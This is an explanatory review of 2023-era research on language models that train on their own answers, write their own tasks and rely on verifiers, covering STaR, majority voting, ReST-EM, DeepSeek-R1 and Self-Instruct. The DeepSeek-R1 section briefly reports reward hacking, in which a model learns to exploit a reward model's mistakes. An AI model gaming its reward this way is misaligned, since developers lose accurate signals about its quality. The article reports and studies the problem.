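# Language models that improve themselves, check their facts and write their own training data: the state of research in 2023

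## What would it mean for a language model to improve, check and teach itself?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Until about 2022, people supplied nearly everything these models learned from. They wrote the text and the sample answers for models to imitate, and they rated the models' output. Over the next two years, researchers began having models do parts of this work, such as writing practice problems, grading solutions, revising drafts, and comparing their statements with each other or with documents. The resulting papers use terms such as "self-improvement", "self-correction" and "self-evolution", which suggest more independence than many of the systems had. These systems often also relied on an answer key, a program test, a search engine or a stronger model that people had supplied.

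### How developers made a language model in 2023

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a fixed mathematical procedure and billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Tao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models*, divide the making of such a model into three stages. Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers collect web pages, books and code, cut them into tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and have the model predict each token from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the training procedure lowers the loss

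L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …],

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text the procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model lowers its loss by reproducing it.

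A model at this stage continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case requests paired with good responses. It changes the model's weights so that the model responds to instructions. In the next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses score higher with the reward model. Even in this standard process, a program does most of the grading, although it learned to grade from people.

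After training, the weights stayed fixed. If a user corrected ChatGPT, the correction became part of that conversation's text and could influence later replies in it, but it did not change the weights, so the next user got the same model. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot whose training ended before 2019 and which therefore has no information about COVID-19. Developers could collect conversations and train a new version on them, but they had to decide to do so and carry out another training run.

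### Getting more out of fixed weights

Several techniques change what a model produces without touching its weights, and almost all the research of 2023 builds on them.

A model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one token according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling, and it means the same model can give different answers to the same question. After the words "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might give Canberra a probability of 80% and Sydney 15%, and it would then answer Sydney in about one run in seven.

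A prompt is the text that a user gives to a model, and it can contain worked examples. If the prompt lists "sea: mer" and "bread: pain" and ends with "dog:", a capable model continues with "chien", even though no one has fine-tuned it to translate.

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, and a model is asked how many are left. If the model first writes "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18", the intermediate result is already in the text when it predicts the answer.

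Majority voting, which papers call self-consistency, samples several chains of thought for the same question and keeps the most frequent final answer. If five attempts at the baker's problem end in 18, 18, 78, 18 and 12, the vote returns 18. The method works when wrong attempts scatter over many answers, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

Distillation, by contrast, does change weights. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. For example, researchers made Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT. The student's gains come from the teacher, so distillation is not self-improvement, though a loose description can easily make it sound that way.

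Three tests recur in this research:

- GSM8K holds about 8,500 word problems in school mathematics, of the same kind as the baker's rolls.
- MATH holds 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions for secondary-school students.
- HumanEval holds 164 small programming tasks, each with tests that the finished program must pass.

A computer can mark all three without human help, which goes a long way to explain why researchers relied on them so heavily.

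### Generating, judging and using the judgement

In most of the methods, a model generates an output, something judges it, and the system uses the judgement. Tao and colleagues describe a more detailed four-phase cycle in which a model acquires experience, refines it, updates and is evaluated. They also distinguish "in-weight" from "in-context" updates, and this difference matters most for what follows.

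If a model samples five solutions to the baker's problem and a judge accepts three, the system can use those judgements in two ways. It can improve the current answer by returning an accepted solution to the user or having the model revise a rejected one. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires extra samples for every question, and a wrong judgement affects only one answer. The system can also use the judgements to select training data. It stores the accepted solutions and discards the rest, and developers fine-tune the model on what remains. Several groups had already used this method, called self-training, to raise scores in school mathematics. Most of the extra computation happens during the training run, and the effect, good or bad, extends to all later answers. The new model can also generate the next batch of training data, so errors that slip through in one round may become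 more numerous in the next.

The same judgement, such as a majority vote, can pick the answer that a user sees or label a question that has no answer key. A model can also write the questions. Training text written by a model instead of people is called synthetic data.

In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that a self-improvement loop run without continuing human annotation and that each round build on the one before. They explicitly allow the loop to include teacher models, verifiers and reward models. This definition is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know whether people must stay involved, but it leaves open where the judgement comes from, which was the central question in most of the disputes of 2023.

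Whatever decides whether an output is good is the verifier. It may be an answer key, a program test, a source, a person, another model or the model itself. Some arithmetic shows what depends on it. Let p be the share of a model's sampled solutions that are right, and let the verifier accept a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of right solutions among those it accepts is then

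pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right (p = 0.6). A perfect answer key accepts every right solution and no wrong ones (a = 1, b = 0), so only right solutions remain. A verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones (a = 0.9, b = 0.3) raises the share of right solutions from 60% to 82%. If the verifier accepts both at the same rate (a = b), filtering leaves the share unchanged, and if it accepts wrong solutions more often than right ones, the selected set is worse than the original set.

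Outside feedback is information about an output's quality that does not come from the model that wrote it, such as an answer key, a test or a document from a search engine. It can therefore correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In what papers call intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and changes its answer using only its own judgement. The result then depends on whether a still exceeds b when the same weights both write and judge the answer. One argument that it should is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, a proposed root can be checked by substituting it into the equation. The counterargument is that the model's errors in writing and judging are not independent. If its training text has left it with a strong association between Australia and Sydney, that association also affects its review of the answer.

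Outside verifiers also make mistakes. Checks against the GSM8K answer key usually cover only the final number, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out passes. Program tests miss bugs. Augenstein and colleagues describe how chatbots' confident tone and fluent style make false statements more believable. Human raters can therefore reward an answer for its tone and style even when its content is wrong.

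Whatever the verifier, filtering is also limited to what the model already produces, so a problem that the model never solves in any sample adds nothing to the training set. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, raises the related doubt that important abilities may lie outside the distribution that a model has learned and generates data from. The same passage replies that a system can generate data using more than the model alone. Program execution is an obvious example.

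### Why researchers wanted such systems

Part of the reason was the price of human work. Fine-tuning needs written examples and reinforcement learning needs ratings, and for advanced mathematics or medicine the people who can supply them are few and expensive. Yang and colleagues also worry that once a model matches its supervisors in some field, their ratings carry less and less information about how it could improve. Tao and colleagues point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which reached superhuman play through games against itself, with no labelled data. The precedent is inspiring but rather special. AlphaZero had a perfect verifier from the start because the rules of chess automatically determine who has won, whereas no such rules determine whether an essay is good or a medical statement is true.

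Falsehoods were the more public problem. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Augenstein and colleagues also recount how an attorney presented a court with cases that ChatGPT had made up. They object to the word "hallucination" because it encourages people to think of the program as a person. A system might catch some of these errors before anyone acted on them if it checked its own statements or used retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to consult, as Microsoft's Bing Chat did in 2023.

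### Would good human text run out?

The remaining motive was a forecast that high-quality training text would soon run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training sets with the growth of the available text. In October 2022 the largest sets held about 2 trillion words, and language datasets had been doubling every 15.8 months. They estimated the stock of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages) at 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, and assumed that it grew by only 4 to 5% a year. A dataset of 2 trillion words that keeps doubling every 15.8 months overtakes such a stock after about three years. Their more elaborate model gave much the same result, with high-quality text likely to run out before 2026. Lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, would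 last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

The forecasters assumed that trends would continue, but listed ways they might not. Training could come to need less data, or computing power could grow more slowly. They wrote that synthetic data "could make the stock of data virtually infinite", but were uncertain about its usefulness and cost.

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate to a later date. They now expected developers to use the full stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* put that stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. According to Fortune (2024), the date moved because developers had learned to make better use of the text they had, and sometimes trained on the same sources several times. However, developers often train a model on more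 text than is optimal for its size, because a small model costs less to run. Using five times the optimal number of tokens per weight would bring the shortage forward by about a year.

The first forecast was not far off by its own definition of quality. Its nine trillion words are roughly 12 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. But developers also used text outside the narrow class that the forecast had counted. Both ways of counting are still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, a thirtieth of the larger estimate, and describes training sets as approaching that limit.

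By 2025 a general data shortage seemed less likely, though public human text was still running short. Epoch AI found that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year and could use up the public human text before 2030, but judged that images, video and synthetic data would probably keep data as a whole from running out. One of its examples of synthetic data is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. Epoch AI estimated that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers were used to generate trillions of tokens of training text. This process of generating and judging text on an industrial scale depended on answers that a program could check.

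The evidence for pre-training is more mixed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), there was still no definitive evidence that synthetic data could fully make up for a lack of real data at that stage, although it had proved useful in later training. Mixing real and synthetic text could speed up training five- to tenfold but did not produce a better final model. A newer experiment by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), gave somewhat more favourable results. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite the same documents as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical expositions. A new model of the same size, trained on both the originals and the rewrites, predicted unseen text better than the best model trained on the originals alone. This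 held at every size up to 3 billion weights. Repeating the originals made the 3-billion-weight model worse after three passes.

This extends human text rather than replacing it, since every rewrite begins with an existing document. The leading commercial models are also far larger than 3 billion weights. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023 as their originals, to limit how much of the text a model had already written.

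## Can a model improve by training on its own answers?

Unlike rewriting, which needs a document to start from, self-training on reasoning can start from questions alone. Training on the model's own solutions can help, even though the model could already write them, because filtering adds information about which ones to prefer.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the known answer

In 2022 researchers had many collections of questions with answers, but few included the reasoning in between, because people had to write it. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, write the reasoning instead. One round works as follows.

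1. A prompt shows the model about ten solved examples with their reasoning and then a new question. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, a program stores the question, the reasoning and the answer.
3. If it does not match, the program asks again with the right answer marked in the prompt. When the model then writes reasoning that ends in this answer, the program stores it without the hint, as if the model had got there unaided.
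4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-J on everything stored, and the new model begins the next round.

The rounds continue until the scores stop rising. Each round fine-tunes the original GPT-J, which limits overfitting, or fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. Without hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it failed, and the loop would stall once it solved no new ones. In one sample prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct, so the model only has to explain why a cart fits.

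The procedure looks like common sense, but it also has a mathematical justification. For question xᵢ with known answer yᵢ, let the model write reasoning r̂ᵢ and answer ŷᵢ with probability p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ). Let 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) be a reward that equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected number of right answers is

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)].

The expectation E is a sum over all possible outputs, each weighted by its probability p. Training can change only p, and by the rules of calculus ∇p = p ∇log p. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to shift the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. Therefore

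∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ)].

Fine-tuning on an output lowers −log p for that output, so ∇log p is the direction of an ordinary fine-tuning step. Discarding the wrong answers and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a policy gradient method, a standard form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR only approximates this, because it uses the model's most probable output for each question instead of random samples and takes many steps on one batch before generating again. The hinted solutions fit the formula less well, since the model wrote them after being shown the answer.

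Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. GPT-J got 36.6% right with worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly. The comparison with 60.0% is more informative because both versions of GPT-J had the same questions and answer key, so the extra 12.5 points came from reasoning that the model wrote itself.

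STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from less than 1% to 32% in a single round with hints. After 16 rounds, the model reached 89.5% on sums of two numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%, and hints made almost no difference there.

Checking answers against a key does not check the reasoning. A blind guess on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, and the program then stores whatever reasoning came before it. Some of the trained model's reasoning merely asserted that the question implied the answer. Zelikman and colleagues also tried to collect more solutions by sampling more randomly, but this produced worse models because more of the right answers followed wrong steps. The method also requires a model that already beats chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller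 model, could not begin to improve this way even on addition.

### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Zelikman and colleagues remarked in passing that a majority vote might replace a missing answer key. Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). PaLM wrote 32 chains of thought for each training question. A program then found the most frequent final answer and kept every chain that ended in it.

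One of their examples concerns a family in a restaurant that orders an appetizer for $10 and four entrees at $20 each and tips 20% of the total. Three samples went like this:

- 4 × $20 = $80, plus $10 makes $90, and $90 × 1.2 = $108.
- 4 × $20 = $80, a 20% tip on that is $16, and $80 + $16 = $96.
- $10 + $80 = $90, the tip is $18, and $90 + $18 = $108.

The middle attempt forgets the appetizer. The vote returns $108, so the program stores the two solutions that reach it and drops the other, without anyone having worked out the bill. Each stored solution then became up to four training examples, with or without sample questions in the prompt and with or without the reasoning in the output. The reasoning mattered. When the researchers trained on the bare answers alone, PaLM's score on GSM8K with a single chain of thought rose only to 61.6%. The full results on GSM8K were:

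| Questions used for self-training | One chain of thought | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| None (PaLM before training) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Questions written by PaLM | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| Real training questions | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training on real questions, the model scored 73.5% with a single chain of thought, nearly matching the 74.4% it had reached by voting before training. The training had built most of the benefit of voting into the weights, so users could get it from one sample per question instead of dozens. Voting with the trained model raised accuracy further. Huang and colleagues also trained one model on six question sets together and tested it on sets that it had not trained on. It improved on all of them, including by 3 to 4 points on two sets of mathematical problems.

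People still supplied the questions and a few worked solutions for the prompt. To reduce this human input, the researchers showed PaLM ten real questions, had it generate more, and kept those for which its answers agreed strongly with one another. Training on the generated questions improved the model, but clearly less than training on real ones.

The method also seems to need a strong model. When Huang and colleagues tried it on UL2, a much smaller model, with 40 samples per question, the GSM8K score with one chain of thought rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, and some scores on other tests fell slightly. The small models that improved a great deal had trained on PaLM's solutions instead of their own, which is distillation. One of them, a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights, went from 5.0% to 33.4%.

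### When a vote helps and when it teaches mistakes

The vote has no access to the truth, so it is worth working out where its benefit comes from. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if three, four or five samples are right, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

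For p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right 68% of the time. For p = 0.4 it is right only 32% of the time. With 31 samples the gap widens to about 87% and 13%.

So a vote strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting would gain nothing overall. It gained 18 points on GSM8K, presumably because wrong attempts there scatter across different answers, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. If the right answer has a 40% share and four wrong ones have 15% each, a large vote almost always returns the right one. But if a single wrong answer has 45%, because the model regularly leaves out the tip on the appetizer, a large vote returns that answer.

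The vote works as a perfect answer key (a = 1, b = 0 in the earlier formula for verifiers) when the right answer is the most frequent, but it rejects every right solution when a wrong answer is.

Training on the results compounds this. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round makes the model's single answers as accurate as its five-sample vote was before that round, which is roughly what happened with PaLM. If the model starts out getting a two-answer question right 60% of the time, its accuracy rises to 68%, 81% and 95% over three rounds, but if it starts at 40%, its accuracy falls to 32%, 19% and 5%. The model's samples agree more and more in both cases, so we can't tell from their agreement whether accuracy is rising or falling.

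Huang and colleagues had some protection against this, because answers with more votes were right more often when they checked them against the GSM8K answer key afterwards. A wrong answer that wins with 12 of 32 votes adds 12 solutions to the training set, while a right answer with 30 votes adds 30. This reduces the effect of scattered errors, but it does little about an error that the model makes nearly every time, because that error also gets many votes.

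### ReST-EM: automatic checks on harder problems

In *Beyond Human Data* (December 2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to outside verifiers, with larger models and harder problems than STaR had used. They used PaLM 2 models, and their training problems were 7,500 from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming tasks from a collection called APPS. They checked the mathematics against an answer key and the programs with test cases.

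Their method, ReST-EM, alternates two steps. In the generate step, the model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem or 64 to each programming task, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. At most ten correct solutions per problem are kept, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. In the improve step, the researchers fine-tune the original model on the kept solutions. An earlier DeepMind method, ReST, also used human-written outputs and continued training from the previous round's model. When Singh and colleagues compared the two starting points, both did about equally well on APPS, but starting from the original model gave much better results on HumanEval, which was not in the training set.

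The letters EM stand for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. The hidden thing here is a good solution y to the problem x. With a reward r(x, y) of 0 or 1, the generate step aims at the distribution

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x),

which is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to a total of 1. If the model gives one right solution a probability of 20%, another 10%, and wrong ones 70% in all, then q gives the right ones 67% and 33%. The improve step moves the model towards q. This alternation never lowers a certain lower bound on the model's success, but the guarantee covers only the training problems. The formula also shows a limit of the method: q is zero wherever p is zero.

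The method raised scores on the MATH test by 5.9 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Repeating the process helped slightly on MATH, where the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On APPS nearly all the gain came in the first round. The test score fell in the second round, although the score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, since APPS had less than a third as many problems as MATH.

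Singh and colleagues also compared the model's solutions with human ones. An ordinary comparison favours the model because it can supply ten solutions to a problem where a person has written one. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 MATH problems with both kinds of solution, and trained one model on one human solution per problem and another on one model-written solution per problem. The model-written solutions still gave the better result. The researchers suggest that these solutions are closer to what the model would write anyway. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the largest model's solutions than from human ones.

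Hints worked less well here than in STaR. In preliminary trials, they led to many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning, so the researchers left them out.

### DeepSeek-R1: checkable rewards on a large scale

In January 2025 the company DeepSeek took the same principle much further. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a base model with 671 billion weights on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. One reward depended on correctness, which fixed rules judged by checking the final answer or running the program, and a second, equally weighted reward depended on the format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, saw no sample solutions at this stage. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

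It differs from STaR mainly in what happens to wrong answers. For each question the model writes 16 solutions with rewards r₁ to r₁₆, and the training gives solution i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose all 16 solutions follow the required format, so the format reward cancels out, and 4 are right. The reward for right answers then has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The rarer the right solutions are, the more each counts. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question has no effect. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model can change at once. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model kept writing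 new solutions as it changed.

The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues think human demonstrations could have held the model back, because people's written solutions often leave out such checking.

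It is debatable how much of this the model learned from its own answers. Its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the crawled web pages included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They credit the result to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, which brought out potential the base model already had.

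Guo and colleagues refused to use a reward model for reasoning problems, because in long training runs the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). They had to use reward models for questions without a checkable answer. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for users, on thousands of curated conversational examples and on rewards from models that judged helpfulness and safety. The last training phase had 1,700 steps, and they used these preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking. They call finding a reliable reward for writing and similar tasks an open problem.

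### Models that pose their own problems

DeepSeek still needed a large stock of problems, but a model can write those too. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method, had already used a model to write practice instructions. In 2025, two groups rewarded a model for posing problems at a useful level of difficulty.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from small computer programs. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, if the program reverses a word and appends its length, the input "pain" gives "niap4". This gives three kinds of task: predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing the program from a few input-output pairs. The system rejects programs that crash, load certain risky packages or give different results on two runs.

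The same model then tries to solve the tasks and gets a reward of 1 for each correct solution. For posing a task, it gets a reward of 1 − s, where s is its average success rate on that task, or 0 if it always or never solves it. Posing a task that it solves in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and posing one that it solves in seven gives 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the model can solve but rarely does, and the tasks can get harder as the model improves.

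The researchers supplied only one starting program, which returns its input unchanged. The method raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model's average score across several mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training tasks were about code. Models trained directly on mathematical problems scored higher in mathematics, up to 45.8.

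The title's "zero data" refers to this training stage. The base model had already learned from human text, and the Python interpreter is about as reliable as an outside verifier can be. Zhao and colleagues also found that a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote what they call concerning chains of thought, and they called for more work on safety.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used no interpreter to check answers in mathematics. It gave a model a topic, such as algebra word problems, and had the model write questions and answer each of them four times. The majority answer counted as right. For programming, the model wrote its own test cases. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations.

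These gains are overstated to some degree. A control run that rewarded only the correct answer format reached 55.3% on linear equations, so about 11 of the 16 points may have little to do with better algebra. Format explained much less of the gain in multiplication, where rewarding it alone gave 82.6%. The scores are also each run's best on the test set at any point in training, which inflates them somewhat.

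One of the published samples shows the danger of voting. The model posed the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, rounded 384 ÷ 104 ≈ 3.69 down to 3, and answered 235. The correct value is about 235.7. If most of its attempts round down in the same way, the vote rewards the mistake. Chen and colleagues say that when a model keeps arriving at the same wrong answer, the method cannot correct it without outside guidance.

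### Does the training add ability?

By 2025 researchers agreed that training on checked answers raised test scores, but they disagreed about whether it taught a model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

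Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the easier one in 30% of samples and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of samples and the harder one never. The average score with a single sample rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 samples, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only the easier one.

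Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families and kinds of problem. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models did better when k, the number of samples, was large. The base models could already generate the trained models' solutions. One would expect this from the formula for ReST-EM, since selection only rescales the probabilities of solutions that the model already writes. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new reasoning patterns.

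The pattern is not universal. Singh and colleagues had found that their trained PaLM 2 model beat its base model at every k they tried, though its lead was usually largest at k = 1. With large k, a model can also solve many problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. To address this, *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026) resamples and reads the solutions to problems that only one of the two models solves. It also cites conflicting results on whether training lets a model solve new problems. In one count, with k up to 1,024, only 0 to 1% of the problems in two test sets were solvable by the trained model but not the base model. Another group reported that prolonged training did enlarge the set of solvable problems.

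The same review of earlier work mentions that in some experiments, even rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced much of the gain. A higher score after training on majority votes is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything about mathematics from the votes.

If training only sharpened the base model's distribution, sampling that favours outputs to which the base model already assigns high probability should have the same effect without training. Some groups have reproduced much of the gain this way, but *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that it did not work consistently on AIME problems. The paper instead recovered 90.5% of the gain by letting the base model write the solution and substituting the trained model's top choice of token only where it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions. The base model could evidently produce nearly all of the solution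 itself, but needed help at a few points where its top choice was wrong. On one problem, it overlooked that two families of solutions overlapped, and the substituted tokens led it to check for the overlap.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model can get beyond the limits of its base model if it trains on easier problems that prepare it for harder ones. STaR had shown something similar on a small scale. Without hints, GPT-J stayed poor at sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. In a later run with longer sums, it also solved many with nine or ten digits before it had trained on any of that length. Nobody measured pass@k for the original GPT-J, so this does not prove that the ability was new. Still, a model that has trained on its own correct answers may be able to solve problems that it could not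 solve before, even with many samples.

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary training runs mostly make models more reliable, which is more useful than the phrase "mere sharpening" implies. Someone who asks a model a question once, and cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, can't benefit from an ability that appears in one sample out of a thousand.

### The cost to calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Self-training may damage calibration, because a method like STaR trains the model only on its correct answers. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect to model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-written text.

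To measure calibration, they asked models whether their own answers to MATH problems were correct and took the relative probability of "yes" as the confidence. They then grouped answers with similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which is 0 for perfect calibration. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, three rounds of STaR raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.2% and the gap from 0.093 to 0.273. For anyone who relies on the model's confidence, the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for the wider gap. The model did, however, become better at giving right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones.

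In the Llama models, however, STaR barely changed either the gap or accuracy. In a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, the gap shrank slightly, from 0.196 to 0.179. The paper's results for STaR therefore do not fully support its general claim of a substantial drawback.

As a remedy, Yeom and colleagues propose keeping the wrong solutions. Like STaR, their method trains the model on its correct solutions, but it also trains the model to answer "no" when asked whether a wrong solution is correct. With the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, this gave a gap of 0.137 and slightly better accuracy than STaR. The 8-billion-weight model also improved on both measures. With the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.7 billion weights, the gap grew from 0.101 to 0.297.

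## Can a model write the tasks and texts it is trained on?

Most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a letter turning down a job offer, can't be checked against an answer key or by running code. To fine-tune a model to handle such requests, developers need thousands of examples with good responses. In late 2022 researchers began having language models write these examples, and soon afterwards whole textbooks. They checked hardly any of this text for correctness, yet training on it worked, at least for some purposes.

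### Self-Instruct: 52,445 tasks from 175

The best-known method is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used the original GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that had not been trained to follow instructions. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one worked example, and put them in a pool. A program then repeated four steps.

1. It draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that the model wrote earlier. It lists them as Task 1 to Task 8 under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and leaves Task 9 blank. GPT-3 continues the list.
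2. A second prompt asks GPT-3 whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative".
3. GPT-3 writes worked examples. For most tasks it writes an input, if the task needs one, and then the output. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and writes an input to match. When it wrote the inputs first, one answer dominated. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, it mostly wrote sentences without any.
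4. The program throws out instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that merely repeat the input, and examples with the same input but different outputs. A new instruction enters the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7.

The similarity measure, ROUGE-L, compares wording. If two instructions have m and n words, and the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order has L words (gaps are allowed), then

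ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

"Write a story about a lost dog" and "Write a poem about a lost dog" have seven words each and share six, for an overlap score of 12/14 = 0.86, so the program rejects the second. "Compose verses on a missing puppy" shares only the word "a" with the poem task and passes easily, although it means the same thing.

The finished set held 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and generating it cost about $600. No step had tested whether the answers were right, so one of the researchers checked an example for each of 200 randomly chosen instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. Only 54% met all three criteria. In two of the failures, the model answered "The house on fire! go!" with advice to fetch a pan of water from the kitchen, and "What is your salary?" with a few lines of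 Python. Even the 54% figure may be too high, since the published examples of valid tasks include directions for tying shoelaces that involve wrapping the lace around the shoe several times.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole set, including the errors. They tested it on 119 language-processing tasks it had not trained on, with 100 examples each, and again used ROUGE-L, now on a scale of 0 to 100, to compare its answers with reference answers. Fine-tuning raised the score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 fine-tuned on a similar amount of data from an existing human-made collection scored 37.9.

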